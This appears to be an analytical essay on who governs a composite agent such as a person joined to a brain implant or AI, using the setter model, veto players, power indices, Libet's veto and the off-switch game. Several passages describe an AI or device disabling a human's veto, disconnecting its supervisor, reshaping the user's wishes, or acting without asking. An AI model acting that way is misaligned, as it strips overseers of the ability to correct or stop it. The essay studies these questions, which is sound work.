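# Whose goals govern a composite agent

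## What a composite agent is and four tests of who governs it

A composite agent is a system that acts as one unit and contains at least two parts that each pursue goals. For example, a committee issues one decision even though its members want different things. A person with a brain implant that adjusts its own output is also a composite agent. On some accounts, so is a patient whose surgeon has cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When the parts' goals conflict and the whole does one thing, whose goals does the whole serve? Voting theorists, control engineers, philosophers of action, neurologists and evolutionary biologists have each worked on a version of this question, under different names and with different standards for an answer.

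### The proposal to merge with AI

Brain-computer interfaces read electrical activity from neurons and, in some designs, write signals back. Their current uses are medical. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Electrodes detect activity in his motor cortex, letting him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, presents him as the start of what Silicon Valley calls "the Merge", the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

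Musk has wanted this from early on. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019), he described Neuralink's ultimate goal as a "long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence" and the interface as the best defence against a future that AI makes dangerous. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk, reached a similar view in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI announced a stake in an interface company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity.

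Tim Urban gave the fullest account of how merging is supposed to help in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay that draws on conversations with Musk. It argues that people put out information so slowly, by talking or typing with two thumbs, that an AI would get little input from its user and mostly run by itself. Musk thinks an AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them. If the exchange were fast enough, the AI would become a third layer of the mind, and the person would experience it as "I", just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk said that human output averages less than one bit per second over a day, and guessed that implants could raise the rate a thousandfold, perhaps a millionfold. He also said that the idea "may help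 with AI safety" but was no panacea.

Musk's evidence that such an arrangement could go well is the brain. He describes the limbic system as the primitive part that produces hunger, anger and lust, and the cortex as the part that thinks and plans. The cortex is far smarter, but it spends much of its effort satisfying the limbic system. "The dumb thing controls the smart thing," he said in 2019 in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*. If an AI were related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system, the smartest layer could end up serving the least smart one, and people would keep a role as what he later called a "source of will". This anatomy is crude, but the argument depends only on the claim that the limbic system controls the cortex.

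niplav objects to that claim in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a collection of arguments for and against the idea, calling the comparison leaky because the limbic system is not well modelled as an optimiser that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals. (An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure.) This wording compares the AI to the limbic system, whereas Musk compares it to the cortex, but the objection applies either way. The cortex evolved in the same body as the limbic system, under the same natural selection, and the two live or die together. There is therefore little reason to think the cortex has a separate objective that it would pursue if the limbic system lost control. An AI that engineers built elsewhere and trained on something else could well have one.

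The limbic system also doesn't always control what people do. People diet, and they finish dull work. In Urban's own example, the cortex pushes toward work and the limbic system toward procrastination, and sometimes the work gets done. A part can therefore control the whole in the sense of supplying most of its aims, but not in the sense of always determining what it does.

### Why joining two systems leaves the question open

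"Merging" is a loose word. Altman's version could mean electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* distinguishes merging from enhancement, which would make people cleverer. niplav found no published explanation of what merging would consist of and sketched some possibilities. A person could rate outcomes that the AI presents, and the AI would then look for ways to reach the ones with the highest ratings. A person could take over part of the AI's thinking, such as its long-term planning. Or a person could have the power to overwrite what the AI is about to do. In the first case, the person supplies the objective. In the second, the person does a share of the work, possibly toward someone else's goals. In the third, the person can stop the AI only while they stay connected, and an AI with other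 goals would have a strong incentive to disconnect them.

On niplav's reading, most proposals for merging people with AI only make interaction faster. Anything a person could do through an implant to supervise an AI, they could do more slowly at a keyboard. If the implant makes supervisors twice as fast, that advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Worse, a person whose goals differ from the AI's is an obstacle inside the system, and a connection that can write to the brain gives the AI a way to remove that obstacle. So merging helps only if the AI is already aligned, meaning that its goals fit those of the people it serves, or if it does not maximise anything.

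This probably understates the importance of speed a little. A power to stop an action is useless if using it takes a minute and the action takes a millisecond, so a faster channel can turn a nominal power into a real one. niplav concedes that enough additional interaction can make a qualitative difference, and ended the exercise somewhat more favourable to interface research. But a faster channel only helps someone who already holds a useful power, and we can't tell who that is from bandwidth alone. OpenAI expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. When the signal is insufficient, the software has to guess, and its guess depends on what its designers trained it to treat as likely or desirable.

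Even if the AI felt like part of the person, as Musk predicts, that feeling wouldn't help much in determining whose goals govern. Elsewhere in the same essay on Wait But Why, Urban warns that a hacker with access to someone's interface might change how that person votes without the person ever knowing. The new conviction would feel like the victim's own, so the victim couldn't use that feeling to tell their own goals from ones a stranger installed.

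### Components, goals and governing

A component is a goal-pursuing part of a composite agent. An implant's battery is a part and not a component, since it pursues nothing.

"Goal" has two senses. In the first, a system has a goal when something inside it represents a target and steers its behaviour towards that target, as a thermostat's setting or a person's intention to be home by six does. In the second, a goal is a pattern in behaviour. A bacterium swims towards sugar from many starting positions and resumes its course after a disturbance, so a biologist can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is seeking sugar, whether or not anything inside it represents sugar.

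The two senses can identify different goals in a single device. In adaptive deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, implanted electrodes record a signal that tracks the patient's symptoms, and a controller adjusts the electrical stimulation in response. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in neural interfaces, describes the aim as stimulating when abnormal rhythms appear, with fewer side effects than constant stimulation causes. The controller's target is a value of the recorded signal. The patient has good reason to care whether the controller's behaviour reliably brings about a steadier hand or only a quieter signal.

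Something can be a component under this definition without being conscious, clever or able to state a goal. The definition also leaves open whether the composite has any goals beyond those of its components. Arbaugh's implant is a borderline case, because its software has a target, but that target is whatever movement he intends. Philosophers dispute whether a person and an implant make one agent, two, or a hybrid, and the definition does not depend on the answer.

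Governing is harder to define, because it is the thing in dispute. As a first approximation, a component governs a composite over some range of matters when the composite's actions serve that component's goals, and do so because the goals are that component's. The second condition rules out coincidence. A committee member who happens to agree with the chair gets her way at every meeting, but she may have no influence. Different components can also govern different matters. For example, a person might govern where the composite walks while the device governs how much its hands shake.

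A part can change what a composite agent does without governing it. A flat battery, for example, changes what an implant does, but the battery has no goal that the change serves. Altman claims in his post that phones already "control us" and that search engines decide what people think, but he adds that the algorithms optimise for what their creators tell them to. On that account the phone is a cause, and any argument that somebody governs the user has to be based on the creators' goals.

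Governing also differs from benefiting and from being responsible. A child with a trust fund may gain from every decision the trustees make and have no say in any of them. A court can make an owner pay for what a dog broke without supposing that the dog was carrying out the owner's wishes. Liability serves other purposes, such as compensating the victim and encouraging owners to take care.

### Four tests and where they come from

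*Superintelligence, Superintimate* asks who is "in control" of the behaviour that results when a device reads someone's emotional state and adjusts stimulation to suit it. There are at least four ways to answer this question.

- Who sets the objective? On this test the governing party is whoever chose the target at which the system aims. Musk's claim about the limbic system is of this kind. With an implant, the answer may lie outside the composite altogether, and some ethicists worry about devices that nudge their users towards goals the designers selected.
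- Who can refuse? Here a component governs to the extent that it can block what the others would do.
- Whose preferences explain the choices? An observer records many choices and asks which component's ranking of outcomes predicts them best.
- Whose goals survive conflict? The observer gives the components opposed goals and sees whose goal the outcome serves.

Political scientists went over much of this ground between 1957 and 1974, in an argument about how to tell who holds power in a society. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He turned this into a quantity:

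power of A over B = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

If a legislature passes a measure 70 per cent of the time when a certain senator backs it and 40 per cent of the time when she does not, the difference is 0.3. Her backing has to cause the difference, because a senator who merely joins the winning side would score just as well. For *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Dahl examined particular public decisions and recorded who prevailed. The conflict test descends from this method, and a great merit of the test is that anyone can check the result.

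Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), that a tally of open decisions omits issues that never come up for decision. They described a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing when the meeting comes. The policy's defenders have exercised power even though no vote took place. Control of the agenda and the power to refuse work the same way. A component with a veto may never need to use it if the others propose only what it will accept, and in that case a record of open conflicts would be empty. Political economists later combined proposing and refusing in what they call the setter model.

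In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes went further and argued that the most effective way to get one's way is to shape what other people want, so that they have no grievance to raise or suppress. To say that contented people are under someone's power, Lukes had to appeal to their real interests, and his critics asked who is entitled to say what those are. His answer depended on what people would choose if they were free of that power, which is hard to observe. Still, it is easy to picture this kind of power in a device that can write to the brain. The person and the device might agree about everything because the device produced the agreement. The test of who sets the objective therefore has to cover the components' own goals as well as the goal of the composite agent.

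The explanation test comes from economics and the philosophy of mind, where observers infer preferences from choices. It has no clear source in this dispute, but Lukes gives a reason to use it carefully. A record in which every choice matches the person's preferences looks the same whether those preferences shaped the device's behaviour or the device shaped the preferences.

### A person, a device and a level from 0 to 10

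A small example lets us compare the tests. A person and an implanted device jointly set a level, such as the strength of stimulation, which can be any number from 0 to 10.

The person's ideal point, the outcome the person likes best, is 4, which is enough to calm the tremor without harming mood and concentration. The device's ideal point is 10, because its makers gave it a target for the recorded signal and, in this example, more stimulation always brings the signal closer to that target. Each component likes an outcome less the farther the outcome is from its ideal point. For a level x, the person's satisfaction can be written as −|x − 4| and the device's as −|x − 10|, so the best possible score for either is zero. The person is indifferent between 2 and 6, which are equally far from 4, while the device ranks 6 above 2. Saying that the device "likes" an outcome means only that its behaviour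 follows such a ranking, not that it has feelings.

At any level below 4, both would rather have more. They disagree only between 4 and 10, where one wants more and the other less.

Real stimulators are simpler than this. They follow a control rule within limits that clinicians set, and they do not bargain. Suppose the level in the example settles at 7, halfway between the two ideal points. The two components may have compromised, or a fixed rule may have averaged their ideal points without either being able to refuse anything. Or the device's preference alone may have set the level, up to a ceiling of 7 that a clinician had programmed in, in which case the person's preference for 4 played no part. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to know who may propose a level, who may refuse it, and what the level will be after a refusal.

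## Who proposes and who can refuse

Those three facts are the inputs of the setter model. Romer and Rosenthal developed it in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) to explain how an official who needs the voters' approval can still end up with a larger budget than most of them want. The official, called the setter, knows how the voters will vote and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If they reject it, they get a default that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or no budget.

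Economists had usually assumed that two candidates compete for votes, which pushes spending towards the amount preferred by the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. A setter without a competitor only has to offer something that a majority likes at least as much as the default.

### Solving the example

Suppose the device proposes a level and the person can refuse it. If the default is d, the person accepts any level x that is at least as close to 4 as the default is:

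|x − 4| ≤ |d − 4|

The device's goal is to get the highest level it can, so it proposes the top of the acceptable range, 4 + |d − 4|. This counts a tie as acceptance, as Romer and Rosenthal do. If ties led to refusal, the device would propose slightly less and nothing else would change.

With a default of 0, the person accepts anything from 0 to 8, and the device proposes 8. With a default of 3, the person accepts only 3 to 5, and the device proposes 5. With a default of 6, the person would gladly accept a lower level, but the device never proposes one, so the level stays at 6.

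If the person instead proposes and the device can refuse, the device accepts any level at or above the default. When the default is 0 or 3, the person proposes 4 and the device accepts. When the default is 6, the device refuses any reduction, so the level again stays at 6.

| Default | Device proposes, person can refuse | Person proposes, device can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
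| 6 | 6 | 6 |

The right to propose therefore changes the level by four points when the default is 0, by one point when it is 3, and not at all when it is 6.

The value of the person's veto also depends on the default. Without a veto, the device would set the level at 10, six points from the person's ideal of 4. With a veto, the outcome is exactly as far from 4 as the default is. The veto therefore brings the level two points closer to the person's ideal when the default is 0, five points closer when it is 3 and four points closer when it is 6. If the default were 10, the veto would make no difference. When the default is 0, the device proposes 8, which is just as bad for the person. As long as the device makes the proposals, the person never does better than the default, and the device gets all the gain from any agreement.

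A patient whose only way to refuse is to switch the stimulator off in effect has a default of 0. If a clinician programmed the stimulator to fall back to 4 after a refusal, the level would be 4 whichever side made the proposals. The patient would have a much stronger veto with the same right to refuse. Romer and Rosenthal reach a similar conclusion about taxes, which they call seemingly perverse: most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them. In the example, guaranteeing the device a level of 3 lowers the final level from 8 to 5.

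The model also gives another explanation for the level of 7, which was hard to interpret earlier. A device that makes the proposals gets 7 if the default is 1. It also gets 7 if the default is 7, but so does the person, so in that case we can't tell from the level which of them made the proposal.

### Old bridges and school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the model with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and spend as much as it can. Building the new bridge means destroying the old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve to replace it. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition would affect whether to build a new one, but not how grand the new one should be.

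Their example has three voters, and which voter's approval limits the department depends on how good the old bridge is. At some defaults it is the voter with the middle ideal point, and at others it is one of the other two. So in a composite with several components, changing only the default can change whose preferences constrain the outcome.

School budgets in Oregon offered a way to test the theory. A school board could raise a certain amount each year without a vote, and had to hold a referendum if it wanted more. Slightly simplified, the amount was:

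default = base × 1.06^(year − 1916)

The base depended on what the district had spent in 1916. By 1978 the multiplier had reached about 37, so a district with a base of $10,000 could raise about $370,000 without asking voters. Many districts had a base of zero and could raise nothing this way. The setter model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low base will spend more, because their voters face a worse default. If competition delivers the median voter's ideal, the default shouldn't affect spending.

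This is a good test because no school board in the 1970s could change what its predecessors had spent in 1916. It is imperfect because districts that were rich in 1916 may have differed in other lasting ways, though Romer and Rosenthal planned to control for demographic and economic differences. In the results they published in 1982, spending did depend on the default, which favoured the setter model.

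Real setters have less information than the model gives them. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), Romer and Rosenthal went on to consider uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. In a later chapter, *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Predicting an outcome requires specifying everyone's preferences, the rules, what each side knows and whether the voters think ahead.

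Repeated proposals can make the setter stronger still. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes one proposal after another, with each approved policy becoming the new default. Even though the voters look ahead and the setter can't make binding promises, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the first default was, provided the range of possible policies is rich enough, as it is when legislators divide a budget. Different majorities can approve different steps. Someone who can veto alone has more protection, because they can refuse every proposal and keep the original default.

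### Several vetoes, and what power indices leave out

The political scientist George Tsebelis extended this kind of analysis to whole constitutions in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the default, such as a president, a second chamber or a coalition partner. The outcomes that every veto player prefers to the default form what Tsebelis calls the winset. If the winset is empty, the default cannot change. If it is large, the result depends heavily on who makes the proposal, because the proposer chooses from the winset.

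When both the person and the device have a veto, the winset runs from 0 to 8 for a default of 0, and from 3 to 5 for a default of 3. For any default between 4 and 10, the winset is empty because one side wants less and the other wants more, which is why a default of 6 survives whichever side proposes. Requiring agreement therefore gives the pair no shared ranking of the levels in that range.

The number of vetoes is a poor guide to how much protection anyone has. Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, but it can help one of the existing players. Suppose a clinician with an ideal point of 2 must also agree. From a default of 0, the clinician accepts nothing above 4, so the device can get no more than 4, which is the person's ideal. A clinician with an ideal point of 5 would make no difference. From any default that the person and the device would both agree to raise, this clinician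 would accept every level that the person accepts.

Two well-known measures of voting power miss the difference between proposing and refusing. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced one of them in 1954. It considers every order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. A voter's score is the share of orders in which their arrival turns the coalition into a winning one. When the person and the device must both agree, there are two orders, and whoever joins last is decisive, so each scores one half.

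John Banzhaf's 1965 index measures a member's power by the number of winning coalitions that would lose if that member left. Here the only winning coalition needs both components, so each again has half of the power. Yet the level may be 8 or 4, depending on which one proposes.

Defenders of the indices can reply that the indices describe a voting rule before anyone knows what the voters want, which is a reasonable aim when designing a council whose future members are unknown. But the right to propose is also part of the rules, and a designer can know who holds it without knowing anyone's preferences. In the 1990s, Geoffrey Garrett and Tsebelis objected similarly to using power indices for the European Union, where the Commission drafts the legislation that governments vote on.

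### When it is too late to refuse

The setter model gives the voters as long as they need. A brain or an implant may allow only a fraction of a second.

In a 1983 experiment, the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it and to note when they first felt the urge. A slow build-up of brain activity, the readiness potential, began roughly half a second before the movement, but people reported the urge only about 0.2 seconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously, and he suggested that the conscious mind can still cancel them. In the setter model's terms, an unconscious process proposes the movement and the conscious mind can veto it.

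A veto alone would be a limited kind of control. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* points out that doing right sometimes requires a positive act, which a power to suppress impulses can't supply. It also cites experiments in which the readiness potential seems to be absent when people make deliberate choices rather than arbitrary ones. Others accept the veto but reject Libet's account of who exercises it. In the model of decision-making in *Predict or classify*, particular brain networks carry out the veto, not a conscious mind acting independently of the brain, so one neural process would be checking another.

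Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, measured how late people can cancel a movement. They had ten people play against a computer. After a green light, each player waited about two seconds and then pressed a floor button with a foot at a moment of their choosing. They earned points if they pressed it before a red stop light came on. In the first stage the red light came on at random, and the researchers trained software on recordings of the players' brain activity to recognise the readiness potential. In the second stage the computer turned on the red light when it predicted a movement. In the third, the researchers told the players about the predictions and asked them to be unpredictable.

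Players could cancel a movement even after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement started. If it came later, they began to move anyway. According to *Probing for Intentions*, which compares ways of timing intentions, Matsuhashi and Hallett had put this point of no return closer to the movement, at about 130 milliseconds. Some of the interval is the time it takes to notice a signal and react to it. Libet's veto needs no external signal, so these experiments don't directly measure how late it could come.

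The 200-millisecond figure applies to a person moving their own foot, but a veto over a machine also has a deadline. Anyone who hasn't objected by then has in effect consented, regardless of the rules.

Brain-computer interfaces that produce speech show how this can happen. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* compares them with predictive text on a phone, where the writer has a moment to reject a suggested word. An interface that produces continuous speech can't pause for the user to approve every word. The user might instead have a command to stop the speech midway, but it can't take back words already spoken.

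### Vetoes built into brain-controlled machines

Many machines that people steer with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, can block a user's command. A wheelchair, for example, may stop when its user steers it towards a wall. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that 18 of the papers it examined, or 27 per cent, explicitly discussed shared control, mainly for emergency stopping, avoiding obstacles and partly autonomous navigation.

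Phang and Hirata (2023), in *Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy between Human EEG and TD3*, built a stronger version, which they call a full blocker. They used EEG recordings of 12 people who had imagined moving a hand or a foot. Software decoded each recording as a command to move a token left, right, up or down towards targets on a simulated 16-by-16 grid. A second program, which had learned by trial and reward to steer the same token, helped to settle some unclear commands. The blocker, a separate neural network, estimated whether a move was risky, mainly whether it would take the token off the grid. It stopped any move it classed as risky and substituted one chosen by the steering program.

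With brain signals alone, the token left the grid an average of about five times in 1,000 steps. With the blocker and the steering program, it never left the grid, and by Phang and Hirata's count the human side performed 99.56 per cent of the actions. The machine rarely intervened, but that percentage doesn't measure its power, because it could have replaced any move it rated as risky. In the setter model, a component with a veto is strongest when the default is its own favourite outcome. For example, if a device prefers level 10 and can get it by refusing any other level, it will get 10 whatever the person proposes.

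The blocker is milder than that, because it lets through moves it classifies as safe. It was also meant to catch decoding errors. If the software decodes "left" when someone meant "right", blocking the move may give that person what they wanted. But the experiment can't show how often the blocker would have blocked a move someone really intended, because the 12 people had imagined movements on cue and weren't trying to reach the targets.

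Other designs give the veto to the person. Some robots monitor error-related potentials, which are signals the brain produces when someone sees a mistake. The review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* describes one setup in which a robot picks a place to drill, and such a signal lets the person correct the choice with a gesture. The review found only 13 suitable articles, all reporting laboratory work.

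Nguyen and Mayer (2026), in *When Noticing Is Not a Command*, propose a household cleaning robot for people who have difficulty moving or speaking. They want to avoid what designers call the Midas touch problem, in which a machine treats every passing thought as an order. Someone who notices crumbs may have guests and prefer to leave them until later. So when the EEG suggests that the person has noticed a mess, the robot only gives a soft chime or a small light. The software then classifies the person's reaction as "confirm", "veto" or "unsure". The robot cleans only if:

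p(the mess seems relevant) > α and p(the person confirms) > β

where α and β are thresholds that the designers choose and might later adapt to the user. A veto, hesitation or no clear response all lead to inaction.

This gives the person a veto without requiring them to act in time, because silence means refusal. They still depend on the software to recognise a refusal, and if it classifies one as "confirm", the robot will clean anyway. Inaction is also not always a good default. Someone who can't wipe up a spill may have to accept an interruption they dislike because the alternative is a slippery floor. Nguyen and Mayer concede that their rule may delay useful help. They plan to test the idea with a researcher secretly operating the robot, but have not yet run the study.

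### Why a proposer would leave the veto in place

So far we have assumed that the veto is secure, but a machine may be able to remove it. In the running example, the device has a good reason to do so, because removing the person's veto would raise the level from 8 to 10 if the default is 0, and from 5 to 10 if the default is 3. The closer the default is to the person's ideal, the more the veto benefits the person and the more the device would gain by disabling it.

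Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would leave the veto alone. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth zero. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. Its incentive to wait is:

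Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +2 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. A human who always decides correctly will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Waiting is therefore better by 0.8, which is the value of Δ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never loses by waiting for a human who never errs, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

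If the human in this example decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 1.2 − 2e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. The more certain the robot is that the action is good, the less human error it will tolerate. If it were 95 per cent sure, it would wait only for someone who erred less than 5 per cent of the time. Sometimes we would want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

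The result depends on the robot aiming for what is good for the human, because uncertainty about someone's wishes makes a machine defer only if it is trying to satisfy those wishes. The device in the running example aims for a level of 10, so learning that the person would prefer 4 gives it no reason to wait for their approval.

Even shared goals aren't always enough. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and give an example about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

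| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant then bypasses a perfectly rational human whose interests it fully shares, because it knows, and the human doesn't, that the old code can do little harm.

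Garber and colleagues also show that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without loss. Still, giving the human more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more often. Better information never lowers the payoff the two can achieve together, but it can change which decisions are best left to the assistant. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect. A faster connection between a person and an implant could therefore give the person better results and fewer occasions to refuse.

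## Whose goals prevail when the components disagree

Someone who never refuses what an implant does may control it completely or not at all. If the person and the device in the running example both aimed for a level of 4, the level would be 4 whether the person set it, the device set it or the two had to agree. An observer can tell these arrangements apart only when the components have different goals.

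### Success, decisiveness and luck

In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), the political theorist Brian Barry separated two reasons why people get what they want. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. Together they make up success:

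success = luck + decisiveness

The backing of Dahl's senator raised a measure's chances of passing from 40 to 70 per cent. If she wants the measure to pass, her luck is 0.4, her decisiveness is 0.3 and her success, the sum of the two, is 0.7. A colleague who merely agrees with the party leaders might have a higher success, say 0.9, but a decisiveness of zero.

Barry holds that people have more power the more opposition they can overcome, so measuring their power means asking what would happen if other people's preferences were less favourable to them. Keith Dowding later used this idea to define an actor's power as the probability that they get what they want if they act, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in what the other actors prefer.

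Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, applied the distinction to voting. They argue that a voting rule alone doesn't determine how successful or decisive a voter is, because both also depend on how people vote. In *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), an early version of a paper they wrote with Ricardo Martínez, a voter is successful when the result is the one they voted for. A successful voter is decisive if the opposite vote would have changed the result, and lucky if it would not have.

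Suppose the person and the device each vote yes or no on proposed changes to the level, and each votes yes half the time. These are the person's scores:

| Rule and voting pattern | Success | Decisiveness | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree, votes independent | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both must agree, votes always the same | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Device decides alone, votes independent | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
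| Device decides alone, votes always the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the person always gets their way but has no influence. Success alone is not enough to distinguish that row from the second, where the person has a veto.

If every combination of votes is equally likely, success is always (1 + decisiveness)/2, so many voting theorists treated the two as the same thing on different scales. *Success versus decisiveness* includes a proof that this formula holds for every voting rule only under that assumption. In the table, it holds in the two rows with independent votes and fails in the other two. A person and an implant that share most of their goals will rarely vote independently, so their success can be far from the value the formula gives.

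Dowding called capitalists "systematically lucky" because governments that want to be re-elected tend to protect business even when business does nothing to make them. Lukes and Haglund think the word "luck" hides too much. They argue that politicians protect business because their electoral prospects depend on what businesses do, which gives businesses a hold over politicians without any deliberate effort.

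The same goes for an unused veto. In the running example, with a default of 3, the person's veto lowers the level from 10 to 5 before the person does anything, so the improvement looks like luck on a literal reading of Barry's definition. But the improvement would disappear if the person lost the veto.

### Changing one goal at a time

The conflict test avoids the problem by changing the components' goals one at a time. The observer gives one component a new goal, keeps the other's goal and the rules the same, and checks whether the outcome moves towards the new goal. The observer then restores the original goal and repeats the test with the other component. Because the observer chooses the new goals, a match between goal and outcome is unlikely to be a coincidence. The test assumes that the goals stay as the observer set them, which might not be true if a device can change what the person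 wants.

It also assumes that the observer knows each component's goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use interventions to find that out. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't behave any differently if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

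Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.3. If the cheese is then moved so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will choose left. It will also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

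The mouse responds both to the ice and to where the cheese is. To find out which matters to it for its own sake, the experimenter makes its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that the cheese was its goal and reaching a particular square was only a means. The equivalent test for an implant would be to break the connection between the recorded signal and the tremor and see which of the two the controller still responds to.

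Many controllers follow a fixed rule and wouldn't adapt if their actions began to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater has been altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps following the same rule, so by their definition it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The same is true of most software that learned by trial and reward, once its training has stopped. A thermostat can still be a component in the sense used here, but an observer has to reset or retrain such a device to change its goal.

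The number of agents also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the system. In a common design for learning software, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. When Kenton and colleagues change one mechanism at a time and hold the rest fixed, they find two agents. The critic's objective is accurate prediction, and the actor's is a high rating from the critic. If the experimenter leaves out some of the variables, the same system appears as a single agent with an incentive to influence the reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but asking only whether the actor or the critic prevails would miss that the two together pursue reward.

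### When the device blends its command with the person's

In shared control, a machine combines its own command with the person's. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common formula for doing so. Applied to the running example, it is:

outcome = (1 − a) × person + a × device

The weight a runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the device does. If each component commands its ideal point and a is 0.25, the level is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5.

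The conflict test suggests that the person has three quarters of the control here and the device has one quarter. Raising the person's ideal by one point raises the level by 0.75, while lowering the device's ideal by one point lowers the level by 0.25. Larger changes have proportional effects, so moving the device's ideal from 10 to 0 lowers the level by 2.5, to 3.

That conclusion depends on both components commanding what they want. A person who knows the formula can do better by commanding 2, because 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, which is the person's ideal. If the device's ideal then drops to 9, the person can command about 2.3 and keep the level at 4. The person controls the level completely, even though the device has a weight of a quarter. This works as long as a is no more than 0.4. At 0.5, even a command of 0 leaves the level at 5.

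Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that adjust the weight as they run, typically giving the machine more weight as its estimate of the person's goal becomes more certain. If a went from 0.25 to 0.75, the level would rise from 5.5 to 8.5 without any change in either component's goal. Other systems divide the task instead of blending the two inputs, so that the person might position a robot's hand while the robot controls its grip.

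### Small changes, large changes and closeness

The setter model is less tidy. With a default of 0, the device proposed 8 and the person accepted. More generally, if the person's ideal is p and the device's is q, the outcome is:

level = the smaller of 2p and q

The person will accept anything up to 2p, and the device stops at its own ideal if that is lower.

If the person's ideal rises from 4 to 4.1, the level rises from 8 to 8.2, twice as much. If the device's ideal falls from 10 to 9.9, the level stays at 8. Judging by these small changes, the person governs and the device has no influence. But 8 is only two points from the device's ideal and four from the person's, so judging by closeness, the device governs.

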